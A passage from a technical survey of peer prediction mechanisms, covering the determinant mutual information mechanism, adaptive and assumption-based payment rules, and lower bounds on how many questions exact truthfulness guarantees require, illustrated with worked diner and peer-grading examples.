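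b = (0.74 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.8.

If Ann had swapped all her answers, her accuracy would be 0.1 and she would match Ben on only 26% of photographs. The formula would still give 0.8 for Ben. He can therefore safely be honest whatever Ann does, unless she guesses at random, which gives the designer no information.

The designer uses the known answers to estimate how Ann's reports relate to the truth, instead of having to know this beforehand. With only a few known answers, the designer may estimate Ann's accuracy as 0.8 instead of 0.9, and would then overestimate Ben's as 0.9. But Ben would still earn more by matching Ann more often, so he still has an incentive to be accurate. The incentive reverses only if the estimate of Ann's accuracy is on the wrong side of one half. The method doesn't suit questions of taste, such as whether a diner would go back to a restaurant, because nobody can know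 the right answer in advance.

### Updating the payments over many rounds

*Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) lets the designer learn the joint distribution of signals while the mechanism is running. In each round, the designer keeps a set of distributions consistent with the reports so far. A linear program then finds the cheapest payments that make honesty the best choice under every distribution in the set. The set shrinks as reports accumulate, so the designer can pay less.

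As long as the designer's set of possible distributions includes the true one, a person can't gain even a small amount by lying if the others are honest. The set may miss the true distribution, but the designer can make this unlikely. Learning the distribution costs extra money because the early payments have to be generous. With N people and T rounds, the total excess over the lowest payments that keep people truthful grows roughly as N√T, so with 100 times as many rounds, the average excess per round falls to about a tenth. Han and colleagues prove that no adaptive mechanism of this kind can do substantially better in the worst case.

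The guarantee is that truth-telling is an equilibrium, not a dominant strategy. It also assumes that people care only about their payment in the current round. Someone who expects to take part for a year might lie now to influence later payments.

The first round is the hardest because no payment for a single question is strictly truthful under every prior. The designer therefore needs some initial knowledge or data, and the model of Han and colleagues allows the true answers to be revealed in a fixed number of rounds.

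### Assumptions in place of data

Two papers from 2026 avoid having to learn the pattern of correlation by restricting the kinds of question or population. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (Witt, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026) studies federated learning, in which participants, called clients, train a shared AI model without pooling their data. Each client sends updates to the model, and the organiser wants to reward useful updates without a test set. Clients can report either labels for a public set of examples or whether each number in the model should go up or down.

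When the organiser learns the signs of the correlations, a client who reverses every report can still earn the full reward, because the organiser comes to count that client's disagreements as matches. In an experiment by Witt and colleagues, one such client damaged the shared model and lost no reward. They instead return to paying for exact agreement beyond chance, assuming that most clients are honest and that the prior is categorical, which means that different answers are always negatively correlated.

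The diner example shows why the majority matters. Suppose one of five diners swaps the answers and the designer pairs everyone with a random peer. An honest diner has three honest peers and one who swaps, so their average payment is (3 − 1)/4 × 0.0552 = 0.0276. The diner who swaps has only honest peers and averages −0.0552. If most of the others swapped, an honest diner would lose money on average.

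This rule has no estimation error, so its guarantee is exact when the assumptions hold. It also takes less work to run, since the organiser can compare each client with a few peers instead of collecting everyone's reports to estimate Δ. But the organiser gives up approximate dominance and must be right about both the prior and the majority. Witt and colleagues prove that the rule tolerates any dishonest minority when there are two equally likely answers and errors are symmetric. For other kinds of report, they propose first converting the data into categories, for example by keeping only the direction of each update.

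*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the question, asking people to rank items such as conference papers or answers from a language model. For every pair of items, a person earns one point if a peer puts them in the same order and loses one if not. This is output agreement, which rewards the diners for hiding bad meals because most meals are good. Comparisons avoid this problem if the items are interchangeable before anyone evaluates them. Before looking at papers A and B, a reviewer has no reason to expect a peer to prefer either one, so the probability that the peer prefers A is exactly one half. Any evidence in favour of A raises that probability above one half, so output agreement rewards the reviewer for honestly ranking A first.

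Suppose each reviewer puts two papers in the right order with probability 0.7, independently of the others. Two honest reviewers then agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, so an honest reviewer averages 0.58 − 0.42 = 0.16 points, and one who reverses the order averages −0.16. Chen and colleagues prove the general result for a class of ranking models in which each person is more likely than not to order any two items correctly. Reviewers may differ in accuracy, and the designer doesn't need to know how accurate they are.

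Within this class, the guarantee is exact. The mechanism has the stochastically dominant truthfulness that Zhang and colleagues defined, so it suits even a reviewer who only cares about passing a threshold. But honesty is not a dominant strategy, because a reviewer whose peers all reverse their rankings does best by reversing too. Reviewers could also agree to submit the same fixed ranking. The designer can prevent this by showing each reviewer the items under different random labels, which leaves them no common order to agree on. Chen and colleagues prove that, among the remaining strategies, only a reversal by everyone does as well as honesty. The method can't tell a designer whether the papers are any good, since a ranking looks the same whether all of them are excellent or all of them are poor.

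## The determinant mechanism

So far, exact guarantees from a fixed number of questions have required some restriction on the population or on the kind of question. Kong's *determinant mechanism* requires neither restriction. It makes honesty an exactly dominant strategy even if the designer has no estimate of the prior and doesn't know which answers tend to go together. With C possible answers, the mechanism needs 2C questions, so four are enough for yes-or-no answers and ten for ratings from one to five stars. Kong presented the mechanism in 2020, published a journal version in 2024, and proved in 2026 that no useful rule with this guarantee works with fewer questions.

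The mechanism is based on a measure called *determinant mutual information*, or DMI. This is the absolute value of det W, where W is again the joint distribution of the two people's reports. For yes-or-no answers,

det W = W(yes, yes) × W(no, no) − W(yes, no) × W(no, yes).

Suppose an agent and a peer both answer the same two questions. W(yes, yes) × W(no, no) is the probability that both answer "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second. W(yes, no) × W(no, yes) is the probability that the agent answers "yes" and then "no" while the peer answers "no" and then "yes". The determinant is the difference between these products, so it is zero if the agent's reports are unrelated to the peer's.

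The absolute value of the determinant, like total variation, has no unbiased estimator from a fixed number of questions. Kong points out that the square of the determinant does have one, because it is a polynomial in the entries of W. The mechanism therefore pays the square.

### The payment rule

For two people, the designer proceeds as follows:

1. Give both people the same 2C or more similar questions, each in their own random order, and don't let them communicate.
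2. Divide the questions into two blocks of at least C questions each, without looking at the answers.
3. For each block, fill in a table with C rows and C columns. The entry in row x and column y is the number of questions to which the agent answered x and the peer answered y.
4. Multiply the determinants of the two tables and pay each person the result.

With more than two people, the designer repeats this for every pair and pays each person the sum of their payments across peers. They don't all have to answer the same questions, as long as each pair that the designer compares shares 2C questions. Aznag and colleagues note that dividing the questions into blocks differently can change the payment. It doesn't change the average payment if the blocks keep their sizes.

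Four yes-or-no questions make two blocks of two. Suppose the agent answers "yes" and then "no" in the first block. If the peer does the same, the table is [[1, 0], [0, 1]] and its determinant is 1. If the peer answers "no" and then "yes", the table is [[0, 1], [1, 0]] and its determinant is −1. If either person gives the same answer twice, a row or column is all zeros and the determinant is 0.

The payment is therefore zero unless both people change their answer within each block. If they do, each earns a dollar when the two determinants have the same sign and loses a dollar when the signs differ.

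### Why the average is a squared determinant

Consider a block of m yes-or-no questions with table M. The product M(yes, yes) × M(no, no) counts the ways to pick one question on which both people said "yes" and another on which both said "no". These are always two different questions, so there are m(m − 1) ordered pairs to choose from. Because the questions are independent, each pair qualifies with probability W(yes, yes) × W(no, no). The same reasoning applies to the other product in the determinant, so the average is

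E[det M] = m(m − 1) det W.

With C possible answers, every product in the determinant takes one entry from each row. The agent gives only one answer per question, so the product again counts lists of C different questions, and the constant becomes m(m − 1)…(m − C + 1). A block with fewer than C questions leaves at least one row of the table empty, so its determinant is zero.

Kong explains that dividing the counts by m and taking the determinant gives a biased estimate of det W, because the entries of the table are not independent. For yes-or-no questions, the estimate averages (m − 1)/m times det W. The designer can correct for this factor because it depends only on the number of questions. The error in Shannon's formula can't be corrected this way, since it depends on the unknown prior.

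Squaring the determinant of a single table would not work, because it would reward noise. In a block of two questions, the squared determinant is 1 whenever both people change their answer. As in the earlier example, this happens with probability 0.1128 if both diners are honest and 0.1476 if the agent tosses a coin. With two separate blocks, the determinants are independent, so the average of their product is the product of their averages:

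E[payment] = a (det W)².

Here a is the product of the two blocks' constants, which is 4 when there are four yes-or-no questions. The coin-tosser's determinants are now as likely to be −1 as 1, so the average payment is zero.

### Why honesty maximises it

If the agent uses channel T and the peer uses S, then W = T U Sᵀ. The determinant of a product of matrices is the product of their determinants, so the expected payment is

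a × (det T)² × (det U)² × (det S)².

The agent controls only det T, which equals 1 for an honest agent, so the remaining step is to prove that no channel's determinant exceeds 1 in absolute value.

With two possible answers, det T is a difference between two probabilities, as agreement beyond chance is, so it lies between −1 and 1. It equals 1 only if the agent always reports the signal, and −1 only if the agent always reports the opposite.

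Kong proves the result for more answers by induction, but it also has a geometric explanation. With three answers, each column of T is a probability distribution over the reports, so it is a point in the triangle of all such distributions. The three columns are the corners of an inner triangle, and the absolute value of det T is the inner triangle's area divided by the outer triangle's. This ratio is at most 1, and it equals 1 only if the columns are the corners of the outer triangle in some order, which makes T a relabelling. With more answers, the same argument works with volumes.

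Both clauses of Kong's definition follow. Whatever S is, an agent earns no more through any channel than by reporting honestly. If the peer is honest and det U is not zero, the agent earns strictly less through every channel except a relabelling.

The formula is symmetric in the agent and the peer, so a dishonest peer can't raise the agent's average payment either, and average payments are highest when everyone is honest. A person who ignores their signals has a channel with identical columns and a determinant of zero, so the mechanism is also informed-truthful. To Kong's knowledge, it was the first prior-independent mechanism to achieve either dominant or informed truthfulness with a finite number of questions. Kong later found others, based on a wider family of measures called volume mutual information.

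### The diners with four questions

For the diners, det U is 0.0276, so honest reporting earns an average of 4 × 0.0276², or about $0.00305. Counting outcomes gives the same result. If both diners are honest, each block's determinant is 1 with probability 2 × 0.70 × 0.06 = 0.0840 and −1 with probability 2 × 0.12 × 0.12 = 0.0288. The average for a block is therefore 0.0552, whose square is about 0.00305.

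The table gives the agent's expected payment for four strategies on each side. "Hides half" means reporting half of the "no" signals as "yes".

| Agent's strategy | Peer is honest | Peer hides half | Peer swaps answers | Peer always says "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.00305 | 0.00076 | 0.00305 | 0 |
| Hides half | 0.00076 | 0.00019 | 0.00076 | 0 |
| Swaps answers | 0.00305 | 0.00076 | 0.00305 | 0 |
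| Always says "yes" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In each column, no entry is larger than the one in the honest row. An agent who hides half of the bad meals has det T = 0.5, so the payment is a quarter of the honest one. Swapping the answers gives det T = −1, but squaring removes the minus sign, so the payment is the same as for honest reporting.

The share is a quarter in every population, whatever strategy the peer uses, because (det T)² is a separate factor in the formula. A diner who tastes the food at only half of the restaurants and says "yes" at the rest also earns a quarter of the payment. Under Shannon's measure, by contrast, the share that a dishonest diner keeps depends on the prior.

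Frongillo calculated the incentive for a diner who already knows their signals. Suppose the diner had a good meal and then a bad one in the same block. An honest peer reports "yes" with probability 0.854 for the first restaurant and 0.667 for the second. If the diner reports honestly, the block's determinant averages 0.854 − 0.667 = 0.187. If the diner instead reports "yes" for both restaurants, the determinant is zero.

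If the other block also contains one good and one bad meal, honest reporting earns an average of 0.187², or about 0.035 dollars, and hiding either bad meal reduces that average to zero. If both meals in a block were good, that block's determinant averages zero whatever the diner reports, because the diner has the same belief about each of the peer's two answers.

### When tastes are opposed

Paying people for agreement beyond chance punishes honest answers if two people have opposite tastes. Correlated Agreement avoids this only if the designer knows or learns the signs of the correlations.

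Multiplying two determinants removes the need to know whether agents tend to agree or disagree, because both determinants have the same sign on average. Kong illustrates this with two people who answer 11 yes-or-no questions and tend to disagree. The determinants of their two tables are −6 and −4, so the payment is 24. An agent who suspects that the peer has opposite tastes gains nothing by switching all answers to match, because this reverses the sign of both determinants and leaves their product unchanged.

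With two possible answers, the mechanism is closely related to Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment for agreement beyond chance, which averages 2 det W, as does the determinant of a two-question block. Like Correlated Agreement with learned signs, Kong's mechanism uses each block to score the other, but it multiplies by the full determinant instead of only its sign.

The size of the determinant matters. Recall the agent who dislikes 1% of restaurants, with a peer who dislikes 45% of those and 30% of the others. Suppose a block has 20 questions and the honest agent reports "no" exactly once:

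- With probability 0.55, the peer says "yes" to that restaurant. The determinant is then minus the number of "no" reports the peer gives to the other 19, which averages −5.7.
- With probability 0.45, the peer also says "no". The determinant is then the number of "yes" reports the peer gives to the other 19, which averages 13.3.

The determinant has the wrong sign 55% of the time, so an honest agent could lose money when the designer learned only the sign. But the determinant's average is positive, 0.45 × 13.3 − 0.55 × 5.7 = 2.85, because its magnitude averages 13.3 when the sign is right and only 5.7 when it is wrong.

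The determinant mechanism gives this pair an exact guarantee with four questions, whereas the bound for learning the signs was about 900,000. But it pays the honest agent less than a thousandth of a cent on average.

### Assumptions behind the guarantee

The proof relies on the following assumptions:

- *Similar and independent questions.* The pair of signals on each question is an independent draw from the same U.
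- *Consistent strategies.* Each person applies one channel to every question, without knowing the other's signals. Shnayder and colleagues could drop this assumption because their expected payment is linear in the joint distribution of reports. A squared determinant is not linear, so Kong keeps it. The proof therefore doesn't cover a person who chooses all the reports together.
- *An informative peer.* Honesty earns strictly more only if the agent has at least one honest peer for whom det U is not zero.
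- *Equal alphabets.* Both people choose from the same number of answers, because only a square matrix has a determinant. The mechanism can't directly compare one person's star ratings with another's yes-or-no answers.
- *Interest in the expected payment.* People want the highest average payment and have no other stake in their reports. They also already have their signals, or can form an opinion at no cost.

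The need for an informative peer is most restrictive when there are many possible answers. Kong (2026) gives a prior with three answers for which the determinant is zero even though the signals are related. With labels added, it is:

| | Peer likes it | Peer dislikes it | Peer is undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent likes it | 3/18 | 1/18 | 2/18 |
| Agent dislikes it | 1/18 | 3/18 | 2/18 |
| Agent is undecided | 2/18 | 2/18 | 2/18 |

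The third row is the average of the first two. An undecided agent's belief about the peer is exactly halfway between the beliefs of an agent who likes the restaurant and one who dislikes it. This makes the determinant zero, so every strategy earns zero on average. Honesty is still weakly dominant, but only as it would be under a flat fee. Shannon's measure is 0.058 for the same prior, so the two people's signals contain information about each other that the determinant does not measure.

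*Determinant based Mutual Information*, an online introduction from Kong's research centre at Peking University, calls this the measure's biggest limitation. The designer could merge the answers into a smaller set, but the guarantee would not carry over.

### Ranking people by the quality of their answers

Kong shows that, in peer grading, the same payments can also rank students by how well they grade, without any grades from the instructor. Kong defines the quality of a student's reports as the squared determinant of the joint distribution of reports and true grades. The ranking requires at least three informative students whose reports are independent of one another given each essay's true grade.

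Suppose half of the essays deserve a pass, and Dana, Erik and Fatima each grade the same four essays. The table gives each student's chance of grading an essay correctly, which is the same whether or not the essay deserves a pass.

| | Chance of being right | Quality | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 0.9 | 0.0400 | 0.0832 |
| Erik | 0.8 | 0.0225 | 0.0720 |
| Fatima | 0.7 | 0.0100 | 0.0400 |

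Comparing Dana with Erik shows why the last two columns have the same order. They earn the same amount from being paired with each other, so the difference in their payments comes from their pairings with Fatima. Her mistakes multiply both of their quality scores by the same factor. She reports "pass" with probability 0.7 for a good essay and 0.3 for a bad one, so the factor is (0.7 − 0.3)² = 0.16. With four questions, Dana's lead over Erik is 4 × 0.16 × (0.0400 − 0.0225) = 0.0112.

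A less accurate third student would shrink this lead but could not reverse it. If that student's reports contained no information, the lead would be zero. Other measures of dependence also give the highest score to perfect grades, but they don't generally split into separate factors for each person, so the instructor couldn't cancel the third student's mistakes in this way.

The payments rank the students by quality, but the gaps between payments are not proportional to the gaps in quality. Dana is further ahead of Erik in quality than Erik is ahead of Fatima, yet the payment gap between Erik and Fatima is almost three times the gap between Dana and Erik. This is because the gap between Erik and Fatima comes from comparing each of them with Dana, while the gap between Dana and Erik comes from comparing each of them with Fatima, whose grades are much less accurate than Dana's.

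The ranking can also mislead. If two students both reward long essays, their grades are no longer independent given the true grade, and their shared bias looks like skill. A student who always fails good essays and passes bad ones scores as well as one who is always right.

Kong's result is about average payments, although with enough essays the actual payments are unlikely to be in the wrong order. In *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, Burrell and Schoenebeck (2021) asked whether the payments people actually receive reflect the quality of their work. They simulated a course in which each student grades four submissions on a scale from 0 to 10. With 11 possible grades, the mechanism needs 22 shared submissions, so with four it always pays everyone zero.

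To get any payments at all, Burrell and Schoenebeck reduced the scale to two grades, above and below a cut-off of 7. They also put the students in groups of four who graded the same submissions. Even then, the payments did not measure grading quality particularly well. This is partly because a course provides so little data, since the reduction to two grades had already discarded much of what distinguishes a careful grader.

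A determinant can also score a whole dataset. In *Data Reliability Scoring*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) consider a hospital that reports diagnoses to an insurer, which can't see the true diagnoses but has related blood tests. The score is the product of two factors, one that depends on the tests and one that depends on how the reports differ from the truth. If two hospitals have the same true diagnoses and the same kind of tests, the first factor is the same for both, so the ranking of the two hospitals doesn't depend on how the tests work, as long as they distinguish the diagnoses well enough.

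Chen and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions on the score, only powers of the determinant have this property. They tested the score on 4,000 artificial data points with five possible labels, corrupting up to half of the labels in six different ways. The average score fell steadily as the share of corrupted labels rose.

Machine learning has a similar problem when some training labels are wrong. The determinant can compare a classifier's outputs with these noisy labels. The noise multiplies every classifier's score by the same factor, so with enough data the classifier that scores best against the noisy labels also scores best against the true ones. This requires the label errors to be independent of the classifier's errors, given the true label. Blurred images that confuse both the human labeller and the classifier would violate this condition.

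## How many questions exact guarantees require

Kong's determinant mechanism needs twice as many questions as there are possible answers, and it pays nothing when the determinant of the prior is zero. Two papers from 2026 show that every other rule shares these drawbacks if it uses a fixed number of questions and makes honesty exactly optimal under every prior. Aznag and colleagues mainly study yes-or-no answers, and Kong extends the result to questions with more possible answers.

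### The expected payment is a polynomial

A rule that uses k questions assigns a payment to every possible list of k report pairs. Because the questions are independent, the probability of any list is a product of k entries of W, the joint distribution of the two people's reports. The expected payment is the sum of these products, each multiplied by the payment for its list, so it is a polynomial of degree at most k in the entries of W.

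For example, suppose the designer pays a dollar if both diners say "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second. The expected payment is W(yes, yes) × W(no, no), which has degree two. The rule can be more elaborate, but the payment for each set of answers can't depend on W, so the expected payment is always a polynomial.

Conversely, d questions are enough to pay any polynomial of degree d on average, as Kong had already noted in 2021. To pay a product of d entries, the designer assigns one question to each entry and pays a dollar if all d report pairs come out as specified. Adding such payments together gives the polynomial. *Testing Conditional Independence of Discrete Distributions* (2017) contains the matching limit from statistics, which is that fewer than d samples are not enough unless some polynomial of lower degree has the same values.

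Apart from an amount the agent can't influence, the expected payment F of a truthful rule must be a measure of dependence between reports. It must be zero when the reports are independent, never be negative, and satisfy the data processing inequality. The remaining algebraic problem is to find the polynomials with these properties.

### Yes-or-no answers

With two answers, reports are unrelated exactly when det W is zero. F must be zero there too, and a polynomial that is zero wherever det W is zero must be a multiple of it:

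F(W) = det W × q(W), for some polynomial q.

Aznag and colleagues derive this from Hilbert's Nullstellensatz, an 1893 theorem about polynomials that have the same zeros. Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment for agreement beyond chance has this form, with q equal to 2.

That payment is negative when tastes are opposed, which F can't be. The determinant changes sign as the correlation goes from positive to negative. If q were nonzero at some distribution of unrelated reports, it would keep its sign nearby, and F would be negative on one side. So q must also be zero whenever det W is zero, which makes q a multiple of det W as well:

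F(W) = (det W)² × G(W), for some polynomial G.

For yes-or-no answers, (det W)² has degree four, so F must be zero when there are three or fewer questions. Aznag and colleagues state this result for any number of possible answers. Their proof relies on the factorisation for two answers, but Kong's results cover the other cases.

| Number of yes-or-no questions | Expected payments that neither person can raise by misreporting |
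|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Only zero |
| 4 or 5 | Only multiples of (det W)² |
| 6 or more | Multiples of (det W)² and others |

With four questions, G has to be a constant. The same is true with five if neither the agent nor the peer can raise the payment by misreporting. With five questions, G is a weighted sum of the entries of W. The payment can't change when either person swaps the names of the answers, because that person could swap them back, so all four weights are equal. Since the entries sum to one, G is a constant. If only the agent's incentives matter, five questions also allow a payment of (det W)² multiplied by the probability that the peer reports "yes".

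At six questions, Aznag and colleagues found a different payment. Let a be the probability that the agent reports "yes" minus the probability of "no", and let b be the same difference for the peer. The payment averages

16 (det W)² (1 + a² + b²).

For honest diners, a and b are both 0.64, so the last factor is 1.82. An agent who reports half of the bad meals as good lowers the determinant but raises a to 0.82, and keeps about 29% of the honest payment, compared with 25% under the determinant mechanism.

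Kong had already built other rules in 2021, using *volume mutual information*. This measures the size of the set of joint distributions of reports that an agent could produce by distorting honest reports. With two possible answers, the set is a parallelogram whose corners are the distributions produced by reporting honestly, swapping the answers, always saying "yes" and always saying "no". Its area is proportional to the absolute value of the determinant. An agent who has already distorted their reports can't reach any distribution outside this parallelogram, so distortion can't increase the area. This remains true if the designer gives some regions more weight than others.

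Multiplying one such weighting by the determinant gives a payment that requires eight yes-or-no questions. Under this payment, the diner who hides half of the bad meals receives about 23% of the honest payment. More questions therefore give the designer some choice over which kinds of misreporting reduce the payment most, but (det W)² is still a factor in every case.

### An answer that nobody uses

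With three or more answers, the determinant can be zero even when the reports are related, so requiring F to be zero for unrelated reports no longer implies that F is zero wherever the determinant is. Kong handles these cases by considering an answer that the agent never uses.

Suppose the form offers "yes", "no" and "undecided", and the agent is never undecided. The third row of U is then all zeros. Kong proves that F(U) must be zero, however strongly the other two answers depend on the peer's:

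1. *Split a row.* Turn a small share of the agent's "yes" reports into "undecided", choosing them at random. Turning them back restores the original table. Neither change can raise the payment, so the split table earns the same as the original.
2. *Move some probability.* In one column of the split table, move a little probability from "yes" to "undecided" or the other way. Merging the two rows still gives the original table, and merging can't raise the payment. The table therefore earns at least as much after the move as before it, whichever direction the probability moved. This makes the split table a minimum, so the rate at which the payment changes there is zero.
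3. *Shrink the split.* Let the share in step 1 go to zero. A polynomial's rates of change vary continuously, so the rate is also zero in the original table, where the "undecided" row is empty. The same is true for moves between "no" and "undecided", and hence for moves between "yes" and "no".
4. *Merge the rows in use.* Gradually move the whole "no" row into the "yes" row. By step 3, the payment doesn't change along the way. At the end the agent always says "yes", so the reports are unrelated to the peer's and the payment is zero. It must have been zero at the start.

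With four yes-or-no questions, honest diners earn $0.00305 on average. But if the designer adds an "undecided" button that no diner needs, and wants an exact guarantee for all three answers, honest diners must earn nothing on average, however many questions they answer.

The argument fails at step 3 for Shannon mutual information, because the rates of change of mutual information jump at the edge, which a polynomial's cannot do. Suppose we add an empty "undecided" row to the diners' table and move probability from "yes" to "undecided" in the column where the peer says "yes". The mutual information changes at rate zero in every split table, but at rate log(0.82/0.70), or about 0.158, when the row is completely empty. This is because the first few "undecided" reports would occur only when the peer says "yes", so they would be unusually informative.

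### The squared determinant again

An answer may be in use and still add nothing that the other answers don't already provide. Recall Kong's example of diners who like a restaurant, dislike it or are undecided:

U = 1/18 × [[3, 1, 2], [1, 3, 2], [2, 2, 2]].

The third row is the average of the other two. In the language of matrices, U has *rank* two, which means that two of its rows are enough to produce the third. Now consider an agent who is never undecided:

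V = 1/12 × [[3, 1, 2], [1, 3, 2], [0, 0, 0]].

If this agent replaces a third of all reports with "undecided" at random, the table becomes U. F(V) is zero by the zero-row result. Distortion can't raise the payment, and F(U) can't be negative, so F(U) is also zero. Therefore, no exact rule with a fixed number of questions can reward the dependence between these diners' signals.

The same argument works whenever one row is a mixture of the others. Such tables form a whole patch of the surface on which the determinant is zero. F is zero on this patch and nonnegative on both sides of it, so it must contain the determinant at least twice, as with yes-or-no answers. This would be a statement about one patch only, but the determinant doesn't factor into simpler polynomials. Kong uses this fact to extend the result to every table:

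F(U) = (det U)² × G(U).

With n possible answers, the determinant has degree n and its square has degree 2n. A useful rule therefore needs at least 2n questions, and the determinant mechanism needs only 2n. At exactly 2n questions, the squared determinant is the only possible expected payment, up to scale.

Because of the factor (det U)², agents also earn nothing under any prior with determinant zero, even if no row is a mixture of the others. Adding questions can change G, but the payment remains zero because G is multiplied by (det U)². Kong proves that a rule of this kind can pay a positive amount for every related pair of signals only if the agent has exactly two possible answers.

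Kong shows that any polynomial that stays the same when the agent's answers are relabelled can serve as G, once the designer adds a large enough constant. But deciding whether a given polynomial satisfies the data processing inequality is coNP-hard when the number of answers is part of the input, so an efficient method for all cases is unlikely to exist.

Kong developed the proof of the determinant factor with substantial help from the language model GPT-5.5. A formal version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof, covers the zero-row result, the determinant factor, the minimum number of questions and the result for unequal alphabets.

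The lower bounds hold even for a condition weaker than dominant truthfulness. Under this condition, an agent with an honest peer can't gain by a consistent strategy, whatever the prior. A mechanism that also deters the joint-task strategies Frongillo studies must meet the same condition, so it needs at least as many questions. The bounds don't apply to approximate guarantees, and Kong leaves open how close to truthful a rule with fewer questions could be.

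### When one person has more possible answers

Suppose the agent gives one to five stars and the peer says only "yes" or "no". Kong proves that, for any fixed number of questions, the agent's expected payment can depend only on the peer's reports.

The proof again starts with an agent who leaves some answers unused. This agent always knows what the peer will report, and gives five stars for "yes" and one star for "no". The payment is zero because the agent never gives two, three or four stars. But any joint distribution of star ratings and yes-or-no reports could come from such an agent distorting these ratings, by drawing a new rating at random with the right probabilities for each of the peer's answers. Since distortion can't raise the payment, no agent can earn more than zero.

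An agent with n possible answers can still earn something when the peer has more. Kong's payment then averages det(U Uᵀ), which is the sum of the squared determinants of the submatrices of U formed by choosing n of the peer's answers. This payment requires 2n questions.

For instance, take the earlier prior for poor, good and excellent restaurants, but let the agent report only "poor" or "better than poor":

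| | Peer: poor | Peer: good | Peer: excellent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent: poor | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Agent: better than poor | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

The three pairs of columns have determinants 0.0375, 0.0625 and 0.0125, and their squares total about 0.0055. The agent can't raise this total by misreporting, but the peer can. If the peer reports "excellent" for every good restaurant, the only nonzero determinant is 0.35 × 0.35 − 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.10, and the total rises to 0.0100. Paying the peer the same amount as the agent would therefore reward the peer for merging two answers.

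The designer can convert the longer scale into the shorter one by merging answers, then use the determinant mechanism. This restores a payment for both people, but the person with the longer scale then has no reason to distinguish between the merged answers.

### Letting the number of questions vary

The polynomial argument applies to the maximum number of questions a rule may need, not the average. In the determinant mechanism with four yes-or-no questions, the payment is zero if either person gives the same answer twice in the first block, so the designer can stop after two questions when that happens. Honest diners both change their answer in the first block only 11% of the time, so they would answer about 2.2 questions on average. The average would not exceed three in any population.

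Aznag and colleagues use early stopping with a less noisy version of the mechanism, which can't stop before the third question and takes up to 3.75 on average. They go further by dropping the upper limit altogether. Their *fast quadratic collision estimator* pays the agent, on average, for how much the agent's report improves a quadratic forecast of the peer's report. It works as follows:

1. Ask both people two questions.
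2. If the two pairs of reports are not identical, stop. The agent loses a dollar if the peer gave the same answer twice, and otherwise gets nothing.
3. If the two pairs are identical, keep asking questions until the agent gives that same answer again. If this takes K more questions, pay the agent K − 1 dollars.

The waiting time in step 3 corrects for how rarely the agent gives a particular answer. If the agent gives it with probability p, the wait averages 1/p questions. A rule with a fixed number of questions can't average exactly 1/p, because its average is always a polynomial in p and 1/p isn't one.

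Honest diners earn 0.0103 and answer about 2.7 questions on average. The average number of questions never exceeds three, whatever the population or the size of the alphabets. The measure is positive whenever the signals are related. In Kong's example with determinant zero, honest agents earn 1/27, or about 0.037. Aznag and colleagues prove that no fixed number of questions can give an exact estimate of this measure, or of any other useful measure based on a scoring rule.

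Sometimes the designer has to ask many more questions than the average. If the agent who dislikes 1% of restaurants reports "no" on the first two questions, and the peer's reports also match each other, the designer has to ask another hundred questions on average.

A more serious problem is that the agent can tell when the waiting has begun. An agent who has said "yes" twice and is still receiving questions can say "no" to all the rest and earn another dollar each time. The guarantee therefore depends heavily on the agent using a consistent strategy. Aznag and colleagues also give a slower version in which the payment doesn't grow with the number of questions. It takes n + 1 questions on average when the agent uses n answers. The agent may still be able to profit by coordinating reports across questions in other ways. In both versions, a dishonest peer can sometimes raise the agent's payment,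 so the designer has to calculate each person's payment separately.

The designer can make the average number of questions as small as they like, so that average alone is not a good measure of what a mechanism requires. Suppose the designer runs the four-question determinant mechanism one time in a hundred, multiplies its payments by a hundred, and otherwise asks one question and pays nothing. People then answer 1.03 questions on average, and their expected payment is the same as if the mechanism always ran, but the payment varies much more.

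Random waiting times can even produce Shannon mutual information exactly. If an event has probability p on each try and first occurs on try τ, then the average of

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(τ − 1)

is −log p, taking the sum as zero when τ is 1. The logarithm is not a polynomial, but it is an infinite sum of polynomials, and an unlimited number of tries makes every term available.

In *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers*, Robertson (2026) applies this identity to a worker that the designer can run repeatedly on the same task, such as a computer program with random output. The designer records one answer, then counts how many further runs it takes to see that answer again, first on the same task and then on fresh tasks. The average difference between the two sums equals the Shannon mutual information between the task and the answer. This doesn't carry over directly to diners, who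 can't taste the same meal again without remembering the first time.

### Ruling out fewer strategies

Kong also gives a rule that always takes four questions, whatever the size of the alphabets, but doesn't deter every consistent strategy. If the agent's reports on the first two questions differ, the payment is zero. If they are the same, the designer adds up three amounts:

- plus one dollar if the peer's reports on questions 1 and 2 match,
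- minus two dollars if the peer's reports on questions 1 and 3 match,
- plus one dollar if the peer's reports on questions 3 and 4 match.

The average is *quadratic mutual information*, the sum of the squared differences between W and the distribution P that unrelated reports would have. It is positive whenever the reports are related, even if the determinant is zero or the alphabets have different sizes.

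The guarantee covers agents who relabel their answers, ignore their signals, or choose at random between the two on each question. If an agent uses the signal with probability λ, the payment is at most λ² times the payment for honesty. Reports that ignore the signal add nothing to the differences between W and P. Mixing several relabellings averages these differences, which can't increase the sum of their squares. The argument holds for any consistent strategy the peer uses, so honesty is dominant within this limited set of strategies.

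With two answers, the set contains every channel. Hiding half of the bad meals, for example, is the same as being honest half the time and saying "yes" without looking the other half. Quadratic mutual information with two answers equals 4 (det W)², so honest diners earn the same $0.00305 as under the determinant mechanism.

With three or more answers, the set leaves out mergers. In Kong's earlier example, an agent who merges two signals that lead to the same belief about the peer scores 1/36 more than an honest one. The two signals have identical rows of differences between W and P, so merging them doubles each difference and quadruples its square. The merged row therefore contributes twice as much as the two separate rows did together.

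That merger loses no information about the peer, but the rule can also reward mergers that lose some. Under the prior for poor, good and excellent restaurants, an honest agent with an honest peer earns 0.0275 on average, while an agent who reports "good" for every excellent restaurant earns 0.0325, about 18% more.

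## Why relabelled answers cannot be ruled out

The determinant mechanism pays a diner who swaps "yes" and "no" on every question as much as an honest one. So does every other rule under which honesty is at least weakly optimal for every prior. Adding questions or peers doesn't help, because a diner who swaps answers sends the same reports as an honest diner with different tastes.

### Two populations with the names exchanged

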